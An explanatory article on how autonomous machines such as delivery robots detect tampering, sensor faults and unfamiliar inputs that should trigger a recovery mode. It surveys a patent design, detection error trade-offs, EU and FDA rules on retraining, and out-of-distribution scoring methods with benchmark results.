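# Detecting the events that should switch an autonomous machine's learning system into a recovery mode

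## What a triggering event and a recovery mode are

Many autonomous machines, from delivery robots and driverless cars to ovens that set their own temperature, are controlled by a neural network, a program whose numerical weights are set by training it on examples. After the machine leaves the factory, somebody can change those weights, or the machine can meet a situation that the examples did not cover. A *triggering event* is a condition that makes the machine leave normal operation and start a recovery action once a detector picks it up. The *detector* is the component that reads data about the machine and its network and determines whether to raise an alarm. *Recovery mode* is the state after the alarm, in which the network no longer has sole control and the machine or the people in charge of it may restore, replace or retrain the network.

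Suppose a pavement delivery robot uses a neural network to turn camera images into steering and speed commands. Someone with access to the maintenance port loads an altered weights file, and the robot no longer slows down at crossings. A second robot of the same make still has its factory weights, but its street floods. Its network was never trained on images of standing water, so it mistakes the water for clear pavement and the robot drives in. To a passer-by, the two failures look much alike. Both should trigger an alarm and take control away from the network while someone works out what happened.

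The two robots need different repairs, though. The tampered robot needs a *rollback*, which restores an earlier, trusted copy of the weights, and then somebody has to secure the port. A rollback wouldn't help the flooded robot, because it was already running the trusted copy when it drove into the water. That robot needs retraining on flood images labeled with the right response, or just an instruction to stay in the depot after heavy rain. Retraining would be the wrong repair for the tampered robot, because training on ordinary street images would start from the attacker's weights, might not undo the damage, and would leave the port open. An alarm that doesn't identify its cause can still stop the robot, which is the urgent part, but somebody still has to work out which repair the robot needs.

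### A patented design

Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries' *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, which became US patent 10,324,467 in June 2019, describes a complete machine of this kind and uses the term "triggering event" for what starts the recovery. The design has two layers. The lower layer is the working network, which the patent calls the implementation neural network. It reads the sensors and produces the commands that run a compressor, turn a wheel or move a robot's arm. The upper layer is an "apex controller" that starts and stops the working network, reads its inputs and outputs, and can change its weights.

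The working network can keep learning on the machine, but in the stricter versions of the design, nothing on the machine can alter the apex controller, which is stored on a chip or in firmware that only the manufacturer's authorised system may modify. The company says this protects the controller from a virus attack and preserves a known baseline from which to restart the working network after a breach. An attempt to modify the controller is itself a triggering event. In looser versions, the controller is ordinary software running on a separate virtual machine, which presumably gives an intruder more ways to attack it.

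The published application *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks* (2019) divides the apex controller into a triggering-event detector, a filter that selects data to keep for later retraining, a database that holds those data and earlier sets of weights, and a manager that retrains, restores, starts or terminates the working network. The detector compares each output of the working network with a set of boundary conditions. Outputs inside the boundaries go on to the motors. If an output falls outside them but the breach could not hurt anyone or damage anything, the controller discards the output and continues operating. Otherwise, it shuts the machine down at once or signals the user to switch to manual operation.

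The detector may consist of written rules, a neural network trained to recognise triggering events, or both. Rules suit limits that can be written down in advance, such as an oven's maximum temperature. In the patent's example of a network-based detector, a speech generator contains a second network, trained on forbidden words, that blocks them before they reach the loudspeaker. The granted claims all concern this version with a checking network. They also require that the machine not use the offending output, a condition that is missing from the main claims of the published application and is close to the definition of recovery mode above. Unlike a temperature limit, a checking network is itself learned from examples and can encounter something they did not cover. Freezing the checking network protects it from tampering but also stops it from learning.

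Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries sorts triggering events into five classes. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the examples.

| Class of event | Examples | What the detector has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or abnormal output | An oven controller tries to exceed the recommended temperature; a car's controller orders a lane change after a proximity warning | The network's commands, the machine's limits, other sensors |
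| Security breach | A refrigerator sends repeated requests to particular websites; somebody tries to modify the controller; two near-identical networks start to give different outputs | Internet traffic, access attempts, a second copy of the network |
| Unauthorised usage level | An assistant returns R-rated results to a user whose account allows only G-rated ones | The user's permissions |
| Change of mode | A car identifies a nearby vehicle with low confidence; conditions call for night-vision cameras | Confidence values, light and weather |
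| Adapting to the user | The user says "update" after the assistant has stored a run of successful commands | The user's instructions and reactions |

Adapting to the user is not a fault, and switching on a night-vision camera hardly counts as recovery. The tampered robot fits under security breach, but the flooded street has no class of its own. It could reach the detector only indirectly, as an abnormal command or as a drop in the network's confidence. The patent allows for the second route, since the controller can discard an output whose confidence falls below a set level, for example 60%. The company's later patent, *Apparatus and method for monitoring and controlling of a neural network* (2023), also makes low confidence a reason to retrain the network on data different from the original training set. But confidence is least dependable in this situation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution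 Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that deep networks are often overconfident about inputs from categories they have never encountered, so the robot's network might well classify the water as pavement with 95% confidence.

For the outputs themselves the patent offers four checks, each in about a line:

- The controller compares the output with an outside limit, and rejects a prediction that defies the laws of physics.
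- It asks whether the output implies a highly improbable or irregular physical response, even if physics permits it.
- It asks whether the output fits the statistics of the input data.
- It compares the output with that of another network that has different weights.

The check against physics is easy to build. For example, a 30-kilogram robot with small motors cannot be travelling at 200 kilometres an hour. The two statistical checks need a model of what is probable, which the description leaves to the builder.

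The patent should treat the comparison of networks more carefully, because what the comparison detects depends on how alike the networks are. Two identical copies on separate virtual machines should agree on every input, so a disagreement suggests that somebody has changed one of them. Comparing them would not help in a flood, since both copies would drive into the water. Networks with different weights are a better test for unfamiliar input, because they may disagree about a scene that neither was trained on. But if both learned from the same images, they may make the same mistake. *Group of Neural Networks Ensuring Integrity* (Abeloe, 2022), a later patent by the same inventor, bases its design on this comparison. It allows the networks to be trained on identical data and lets the controller stop using their output when they are no longer consistent enough.

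Once the detector has fired, the apex controller can take one or more of seven actions. It can hand the machine to a person, hand it to a backup set of networks, or use the backup networks first and a person afterwards. It can also start emergency procedures and call a person to take over, stop the machine, begin a self-shutdown, or retrain all or part of the working network. Different events can lead to different actions, and actions can be combined. For example, the machine can run on its backup network while the controller retrains the one that caused the alarm. The backup here is another neural network, often a near copy, whereas a *fallback controller* usually means something simpler that is trusted to keep the machine safe. The list omits rollback, although the description covers it elsewhere. The database may keep, for example, three earlier versions of the weights to restore after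 a virus attack. Before a retrained network returns to service, the controller feeds it random or stored test inputs and discards the new training data if any output breaches a boundary. A network that performs its task badly can still pass this test if its outputs stay within the boundaries.

The usual practice is to pool data from many machines, retrain centrally and send out new weights. The company objects that pooled data do not fit a machine to its local conditions, that collecting them can violate users' privacy, that a machine that meets something new has to wait for the next pooled data set, and that remote updates give a virus a way in. The objection about waiting is the strongest for the flooded robot, which could in principle learn about its own street within the day. But someone or something would still need to supply the right response to standing water, because the robot can't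 learn it from its own recent behaviour. The security objection is weaker than it looks. Retraining on the machine removes one route to the weights, but it also lets anyone who can influence what the robot sees influence what it learns.

The patent describes a design and reports no detection rates, false alarm counts or trials on a real machine. It includes a sample program that responds to a triggering event by exiting. The patent is useful as a list of parts and options, but other evidence is needed to determine whether any particular detector would work within the design.

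### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A detector can be wrong in two ways.

| | A triggering event has occurred | No triggering event has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Detection | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed detection | Normal operation |

A *false alarm* takes control away from a network that is working properly, and may strand a food-delivery robot on the pavement. A *missed detection* leaves a failing network in control. The table omits *detection delay*, the time between the start of an event and the alarm. If the delay is so long that the alarm can't help, as when the robot is already under water, the event counts here as a missed detection.

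Most detectors compute an *anomaly score*, a number that measures how far an observation departs from normal, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of the threshold with a simulated stream of random numbers. The numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 until observation 500, when the mean rises to 0.1, a shift too small to see in a plot of the data. A running statistic stays near zero before the change and drifts upward after it. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch the change much sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm at observation 112.

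Xie and colleagues note that 60 observations take two months if readings are daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second. If the delivery robot's detector scores its operation in one-minute *windows*, stretches that it treats as single units, the same delay is an hour. At walking pace, the robot covers about 80 metres in a single window, so a score per window cannot keep it out of the water. A check on each command or each image has to do that. Windows suit slower problems, such as altered weights whose effects show only at crossings, or *drift*, a lasting change after deployment in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

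False alarms must also be measured over time. The usual measure is the false-alarm rate, which is one divided by the average number of observations before the first false alarm on a stream that never changes. If each observation covers a one-minute window, a rate of one in a thousand means a false alarm about every 17 hours of operation for one robot, and every ten minutes across a fleet of a hundred.

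Published false-positive figures are not always comparable, because the term has two meanings. In change detection, a false positive is a false alarm. Yang and colleagues, describing how researchers score anomaly detectors, count normal data as the positive class, so a false positive is a missed detection, meaning an anomaly that the detector let through as normal.

### The fields that supply detectors

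Anomaly detection starts from a description of normal data and flags whatever departs from it. Novelty detection uses much the same methods, and some authors treat the names as synonyms. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly, and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two by the user's attitude, since a user doing anomaly detection treats the odd item as erroneous or malicious, while one doing novelty detection treats it as something to learn from. The tampered robot and the flooded one differ in roughly this way. A related method looks for *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike those in the network's training data. These inputs don't always cause errors, and many errors happen on familiar inputs, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats detecting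 wrong predictions on familiar data as a separate problem.

Change detection monitors a stream of data for the moment when its statistics shift. It can detect changes too small to see in any single observation, but only after a delay. Intrusion detection, which comes from computer security, compares system activity such as traffic and logins with signatures of known attacks or a profile of normal use. It may catch the person at the maintenance port before the robot moves, but it can't detect a flood. Fault detection, from control engineering, compares sensor readings with the predictions of a physical model of the machine. If a given current through a wheel motor should produce a given speed and doesn't, a wheel is slipping or a sensor has failed. Engineers can write such a model for a motor, but not for choosing the right steering command from a street scene.

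Runtime assurance is more a way of arranging a machine around a detector than a method of detection. Engineers assume the complex controller can't be fully verified, so they add a monitor and a fallback controller that can take over. The monitor needs a definition of safety in quantities the machine can measure, such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Some hazards are hard to express in those terms, such as standing water that the camera network has labelled as pavement.

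## Listing the events and the response each one calls for

Safety engineers list triggering events by working backwards from harm. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) review research on monitors for networks that interpret sensor data and describe two steps. Engineers first analyse the hazards and write each safety objective in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not hit a person". They then restate each objective as a condition on quantities that the monitor can observe while the machine is running.

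### From a hazard to a measurable condition

A laser rangefinder makes the second step easy because it measures distance in metres. The monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the robot needs to stop. Suppose the delivery robot moves at walking pace, about 1.3 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels about 0.7 metres before stopping. A person walking towards it at the same pace covers another 1.1 metres in that time. The condition for braking is therefore a laser reading below 1.8 metres, which a technician can check with a tape measure.

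A camera image is a grid of brightness values, none of which reliably rises or falls when a person steps closer. In practice, a neural network has to find the person first, and it is often the same network that the monitor is supposed to check. Ferreira and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a rule directly on pixels.

Relying on the laser for everything can make a machine stop unnecessarily. For example, a car's emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple range reading doesn't distinguish the two, so the car would have to stop for both. Similarly, a delivery robot that stops for anything within 1.8 metres would halt at every lamp post on a narrow pavement and might never arrive.

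Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the condition has to refer to the network itself, meaning its input, its internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) or its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar division in its guidance on runtime monitoring, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The three monitoring targets are the input, the output and the "situation representation", the network's internal encoding of the scene. Such conditions indicate a hazard less directly than a laser reading does, because it takes several inferences to get from unusual activations to the conclusion that the robot is about to hit someone.

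Information about the machine's situation can shorten the gap. Dreossi and colleagues, cited in a survey by Ferreira and colleagues, found that errors in a car's obstacle detector were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. If the delivery robot misreads a shop sign 40 metres away, no harm is likely, but missing a child at three metres could be a disaster. A monitor with access to the robot's speed and its distance from the kerb could reserve its strictest checks for moments when an error would be dangerous. As of 2024, Ferreira and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied this idea to monitors for neural networks.

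### Five classes of threat

The survey sorts the inputs that lead to dangerous predictions into five classes, counting its two kinds of distributional shift separately. The simplest class is familiar data that the model still gets wrong. The best image classifier the survey cites mislabels about 9% of a standard test set, even though the images resemble its training data.

A novelty is an object that belongs to none of the network's categories. For example, Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, has no category for dogs, so every label that a network trained on Cityscapes can give to a dog crossing the road is wrong. The response to a novelty therefore can't depend on getting a better answer from the same network.

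Covariate shift changes how the data look but not what they show. Causes include fog, snow, darkness, and dead pixels or electrical noise in the camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds software faults, such as a module that calculates a temperature in Celsius for a system that uses Fahrenheit. Depending on the cause, the machine may be able to clean up the image or switch to a backup sensor.

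Neither remedy works for a semantic shift, in which a familiar kind of object has unfamiliar attributes or appears in an unusual position. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that must now detect people in winter coats, and of a truck lying on its side. The image may still be sharp. They suggest that a detector could look for features that stay the same across seasons, such as faces, though researchers did not design methods of this kind for monitoring.

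An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network give a wrong output with high confidence. For example, an attacker can paint black lines on a road so that a car's network classifies them as lane markings. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a dedicated monitor for such attacks because a general-purpose monitor is likely to miss them.

The class of an event can depend on the network's design. The delivery robot's network outputs steering and speed commands. It could already output a correct response to the flooded street, a speed of zero, so the flood counts as a shift. For a network that sorted the ground into pavement, road and grass, standing water would be a novelty, and its maker would have to add a category as well as new images. The tampered robot fits none of the five classes because they all describe inputs, and altered weights can make a network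 fail on an ordinary street in good light.

### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Much of the research on monitoring networks tries to detect out-of-distribution inputs, so it is tempting to make unfamiliarity the trigger. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, and that a monitor should try to catch the network's errors. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

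D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input inside the scope and rejects all others. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining the network changes which inputs the monitor should reject.

The inputs within a network's scope, meaning those it handles correctly, are not always the ones that resemble its training data. A network can generalise to unfamiliar inputs, and a detector that rejects such inputs will then discard correct answers. It can also fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data, and the detector will miss those errors. There is also no clear border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a set of small photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, and at four times the brightness it fell to 37.9%.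 A detector that rejected every picture at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for every error.

To test the unfamiliarity approach at its best, they then used the known origin of each image to simulate a detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. The experiment covered 27 test sets and two network designs. In at least half of the 18 tests with novel categories, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and adversarial attack.

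The 7% probably understates the problem for a working robot, because the result depends on how common novel inputs are. For example, a network might get 6.3% of familiar images and all novel images wrong. If half the images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If one image in a hundred is novel, it catches only 14%, because the rest of the errors occur on familiar images. A robot that travels the same few streets every day is probably closer to the second case.

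Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at catching errors than at spotting unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which flags internal values outside the ranges recorded in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar images. The examples of normal data usually include training images that the network misclassified. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving misclassified images out raised the average share of errors caught by a basic version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

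The difficulty with this argument is that a running robot has no access to Ω(x). Ferreira and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call this the oracle problem because the true answer is often unavailable during operation, so engineers have to record the data and label them afterwards. Actual harm comes later still, and a robot can confirm a collision only after it has happened. But it can compute how unfamiliar an image is before acting on it.

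The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Guérin and colleagues say that most existing detectors need no modification, but they want builders to score them before deployment by the errors they catch on labelled test data. Unfamiliarity then remains one sign of trouble among several. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes the same view and treats unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error at best. This seems right, but labelled test data contain only the situations that somebody thought to collect, and the flood was not among them. If nobody foresaw an event, builders have no error count for it, and unfamiliarity may be the robot's only warning.

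*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a definition of scope that a machine could check as it runs. An input is in scope if the network's internal encoding contains the meaningful features its final stage relies on. If those features are missing, the machine should discard the prediction. This check could catch an image that looks normal but produces a confident answer without relying on those features. It differs from the test in Guérin and colleagues' definition because a network may encode the right features and still give the wrong answer.

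Even an error may do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how a car drives, while missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. An unfamiliar image might justify slowing the delivery robot on an empty pavement but stopping it at the edge of a road.

### Matching events to responses

Hodge and colleagues say the plan for responding to a monitor's alerts should define the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact, and the steps to fix the problem. The table applies this to the delivery robot. Its entries are examples, and a builder would add others after a hazard analysis of the actual machine.

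| Event | Observable sign | First response | Could retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | The weights file differs from the factory copy | Stop, then roll back and secure the port | No. It would start from the attacker's weights |
| Adversarial input, such as painted lines | The camera network's reading conflicts with the map or the laser | Slow down, disregard the camera network, call a person | Partly. It may harden the network against known attacks |
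| Broken or dirty camera | Noise, blur or dead pixels; a second camera disagrees | Switch to the backup camera or stop; clean or repair | No. The fault would remain |
| Fog, darkness or heavy rain | Unusual brightness or contrast; water drops on the lens | Slow down, clean up the image, or wait | Yes, with labelled images from those conditions |
| New kind of obstacle | The laser detects an object where the network reports clear ground | Stop and ask a person | Yes, with new images and perhaps a new category |
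| Familiar object in an unfamiliar form | Unusual activations; labels that flicker from frame to frame | Treat it as an obstacle and keep clear | Yes, with more varied examples |
| Error on a familiar scene | The output conflicts with another sensor or breaks a physical limit | Discard the output and use the fallback controller | Sometimes. Some errors will remain |
| Lasting change in the neighbourhood | Anomaly scores rise over days or weeks | Restrict the route and collect data | Yes, once somebody has labelled the new data |

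Most of the first responses are to slow down, stop or ignore the network. But stopping is not safe everywhere. Ferreira and colleagues warn against emergency braking on a motorway, and it would be similarly unsafe for the robot to stop in the middle of a crossing.

A wrong diagnosis becomes harmful when it leads to the wrong response in the last column. A broken camera, for example, needs a technician. If the company instead retrained the network on the noisy images, the network might learn to work despite the noise, and the fault would be harder to notice as it got worse.

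### The delivery robot's working day

The later calculations use one hypothetical robot. It works 10 hours a day, and its detector gives each one-minute window a single anomaly score, so it scores 600 windows a day. A genuine triggering event, of any kind in the table, occurs once in 50 working days, so one window in 30,000 contains an event.

Some events last longer than a minute. Altered weights, for instance, stay altered until somebody restores them. The example counts only the first window of each event, when an alarm is most useful. It also assumes that separate checks on each image and command handle emergencies that can't wait a minute. Although each robot has only one event in 50 days, a fleet of a hundred would average two a day.

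### Which responses the rules allow the machine to take alone

Braking, handing over to a fallback controller or reloading the factory weights keeps a robot within the design its maker tested. Regulators in the European Union and the United States pay most attention when a robot retrains itself, which makes it a somewhat different product.

The EU's AI Act places its main technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which their makers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must include measures to detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. The list doesn't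 mention replacing the weights of a machine already in service, but the general duty to resist unauthorised changes appears to cover it.

Article 15 also requires the makers of systems that go on learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that such feedback loops can cause the data to shift. For example, if the delivery robot learns to avoid a street, it stops collecting images of that street, so its next round of training will include even fewer of them.

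Article 43(4) covers retraining. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the text from before the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the maker determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes. Under these rules, a machine could retrain itself within limits its maker had set in advance. Neither text mentions rollback, but restoring a version that has already passed assessment presumably modifies nothing.

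These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

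The same regulation moved machinery out of Section A, which matters more for the delivery robot because it is probably machinery. Only a few provisions of the Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and Articles 15 and 43 are not among them. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The amendment, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires these additions to apply by 2 August 2028 and to reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15, along with Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. The duty to detect attacks should therefore apply to the robot through the Machinery Regulation. The list omits Article 43, so its allowance for planned learning may not carry over, and the maker of a self-retraining robot will have to check how the machinery rules treat modified products.

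In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable scheme for medical devices, which would cover a surgical robot but not a delivery robot. The FDA issued the final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes the December 2024 version, under which a plan should contain the changes the maker intends, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the maker can carry out each covered change without a new marketing application. Other modifications can still require one. Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not binding, quoting the FDA's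 statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

Both schemes favour changes that the maker can describe in advance. Retraining for night-time images suits them, because the maker can specify the data, the tests and the acceptable results before the first sale. The flood is a poor fit because the robot needs retraining to handle standing water, which nobody planned for. In such an event, the maker can let the robot stop and save its images automatically, but should expect people to label the data, test the new weights and check whether the change needs fresh approval.

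## Recognising a single unfamiliar input

In their 2009 survey of anomaly detection, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar divide anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones. A point anomaly is a single observation that is odd by itself, such as a camera image of a pavement under water. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its circumstances, such as a dark image from the delivery robot's camera at noon, which would be normal at ten in the evening. A collective anomaly is a set of observations that are odd together although each one looks normal. For example, a frozen camera may send the same clear picture of an empty pavement a hundred times in a row.

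A detector that scores one input at a time suits point anomalies. It can also find contextual ones if the builder supplies the context, for example by keeping separate descriptions of normal images for day and night. It can't detect the frozen camera, which requires comparing observations over time.

Hodge and colleagues separate unfamiliar inputs that fall outside the machine's operating domain (the conditions its makers designed it for) from those inside the domain that the network never learned properly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the car should be able to handle it. Anomaly scores mostly measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data, so they can miss a machine leaving its domain. If the delivery robot strays onto a dual carriageway, its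 camera may show only ordinary tarmac, and checking its position against a map would be a better alarm.

### Confidence and energy

Suppose the robot has a network that sorts the ground ahead into pavement, road and grass. The last layer produces one number per category, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

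The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and it is what people usually mean by a network's confidence. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the same logits without dividing by their total. In its simplest form it is

E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

A higher energy, meaning a less negative one, suggests an unfamiliar input. The table gives both scores for three hypothetical scenes.

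| Scene | Logits for pavement, road, grass | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement | 8, 3, 1 | 99% | −8.0 |
| Kerb, half pavement and half road | 5, 5, 0 | 50% | −5.7 |
| Flooded pavement | 4, 1, −1 | 95% | −4.1 |

A rule that discards outputs below 60% confidence, like the example in the Apex patent, would reject the kerb and accept the flood. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The flood produces weaker logits than dry pavement does, but the pavement logit still leads by 3, enough for 95% confidence. Energy also reflects the overall size of the logits, so an alarm for any energy above −5 would catch the flood and accept the kerb. This works only because the flood's logits are small in this example. If the flood produced logits of 8, 3 and 1, both scores would be the same as for dry pavement.

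Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed the logits. But they work only with a network that chooses between categories. The robot's main network outputs steering and speed, so neither score applies to it unless its maker also divides those commands into categories.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* how a network can be confident and wrong. A network trained to tell trucks from cars learns the features that separate the two, and its training doesn't require it to learn anything else about them. If a dog shares some of those features with trucks, the network can label it a truck with high confidence, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and there is no category for anything else. The robot's network might separate pavement from grass by greyness and smoothness. Still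 water under a cloudy sky is grey and very smooth, so by those features it could look more like pavement than real pavement does.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For confidence, energy and similar scores, they set thresholds that 95% of familiar images would pass. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

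Low confidence is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so the network's confidence in any one label is rightly low, as it is at the kerb. Li and colleagues measured how well detectors told these photographs from unfamiliar ones, using the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. The AUROC reached only about 0.6, while guessing gives 0.5. Raising the robot's cut-off from 60% to 96% would catch the flood in the table but also reject many more ordinary scenes.

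### Distance, reconstruction and disagreement

Mahalanobis distance reads the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. The builder first computes the average features μ_c of the training images in each category, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score of an image with features z is its squared distance from the nearest category:

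M = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse of Σ gives more weight to departures in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two features vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and pavement images average 10 and 4 on them. An image of flooded pavement with values of 12 and 6 is 2 above average on both. The first feature adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score and the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16, for a total of 17. Ordinary pavement images would average about 2.

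Computing this score takes little work compared with running the network, since the matrix has only a million entries for 1,000 features. A builder can also apply the score to the steering network by treating all its training images as one group.

Mahalanobis distance fails when the network gives familiar and unfamiliar things the same features. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A network that was never trained to distinguish water from pavement may also give both the same features.

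An autoencoder avoids depending on those features. It is a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. After training on normal images only, it should rebuild normal images well and others badly, so the score is the squared difference between the image x and the rebuilt version x̂:

R = ‖x − x̂‖²

If three pixels have brightnesses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the rebuilt pixels have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the error is the sum of the squared differences, 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.29. The autoencoder reads the raw image, so it can detect a difference that the main network discards. However, this requires running a second network on every image.

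The weakness is that an unfamiliar image can still be easy to rebuild. An unfamiliar sheet of flat water may be easier to rebuild than a familiar leafy hedge. Li and colleagues report a similar failure with the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Its error in removing noise did not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Another option is to train several networks separately and measure how far their answers differ. A common measure takes the uncertainty of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual networks:

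D = H(average of p_i) − average of H(p_i)

H is the entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two categories. Suppose one network gives 90% pavement and 10% road, and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's entropy is 0.47 bits, and subtracting this from 1 gives a disagreement of 0.53 bits. If both networks give 50% to each category, as they might at the kerb, the disagreement is zero. Disagreement is therefore better than confidence at avoiding false alarms on ambiguous but familiar scenes.

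Running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one, and they miss any input that they all get wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues add that such networks disagree less as the training data grow. They also tested a related method that keeps a range of plausible weights for one network's last layer. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs and approached the performance of an ordinary single network. This is a problem for a company that keeps collecting data from its robots, since the detector could weaken as the network improves.

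### Results on test images

Researchers usually compare these scores on OpenOOD, a benchmark from 2022. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), it treats one dataset as familiar, often CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and treats other datasets as unfamiliar. The "near" unfamiliar datasets contain new categories that resemble the familiar ones, and the "far" ones contain quite different material, such as handwritten digits. Genç et al. (2026) report in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* that version 1.5 added more datasets and settings. The near tests are more relevant to the robot, because a flooded pavement still resembles a dry one.

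Newer benchmarks cover other kinds of image. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports tests on OpenOOD and two of these newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444. The detectors were retuned for each benchmark because most of the methods had been tuned on natural photographs. A robot maker would probably have to retune them for its own cameras and streets.

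The best detector for a network depends on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original version, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. So a company that retrains its robot's network to make it more accurate should retest the detector with the new network.

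The hardest recent test uses images that ImageNet's makers had labelled wrongly. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 categories. Two annotators examined each image, with help from a language model's description and a reverse image search, and a third joined when they disagreed. The final test contains 655 images that clearly show something outside those categories. Because these images come from ImageNet itself, a detector could not succeed just by detecting a different style of photograph.

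With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best of 168 combinations of network and detector still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. For one strong network, EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues also report how the best of the 21 detectors did on each of 14 earlier datasets. The best detector accepted 1.2% of the unfamiliar images in a set of plant photographs, 48.2% in the hardest earlier set and 65.0% in the new one. Even these figures are optimistic, because each comes from the detector that did best on that dataset, and a robot maker has to choose a detector before seeing the results.

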